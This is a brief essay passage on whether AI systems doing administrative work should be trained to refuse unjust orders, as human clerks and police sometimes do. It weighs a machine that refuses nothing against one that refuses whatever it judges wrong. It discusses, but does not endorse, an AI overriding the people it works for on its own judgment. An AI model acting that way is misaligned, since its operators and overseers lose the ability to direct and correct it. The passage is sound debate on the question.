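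People have always used powerful tools for foolish and cruel purposes, and societies deal with this through laws, courts and elections. A critic could therefore say, largely correctly, that this question has little to do with AI. The same point counts against anyone who expects AI researchers to deliver friendliness by themselves. But those institutions depend partly on ordinary people's willingness to disobey. A ruler who wants to punish his opponents needs clerks to list them and police to arrest them, and some of the clerks and police may refuse, delay or warn the people on the list. If machines do the clerks' work, they will refuse only if someone has trained them to.

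A technical choice about training can strengthen or remove a political safeguard. A machine that refuses nothing gives a ruler everything he asks for. If a machine instead refuses whatever it judges to be wrong, people have to rely on its judgement and that of the company that trained it. Engineers can make either machine more reliable, but they have no special authority to choose between them for everyone else.
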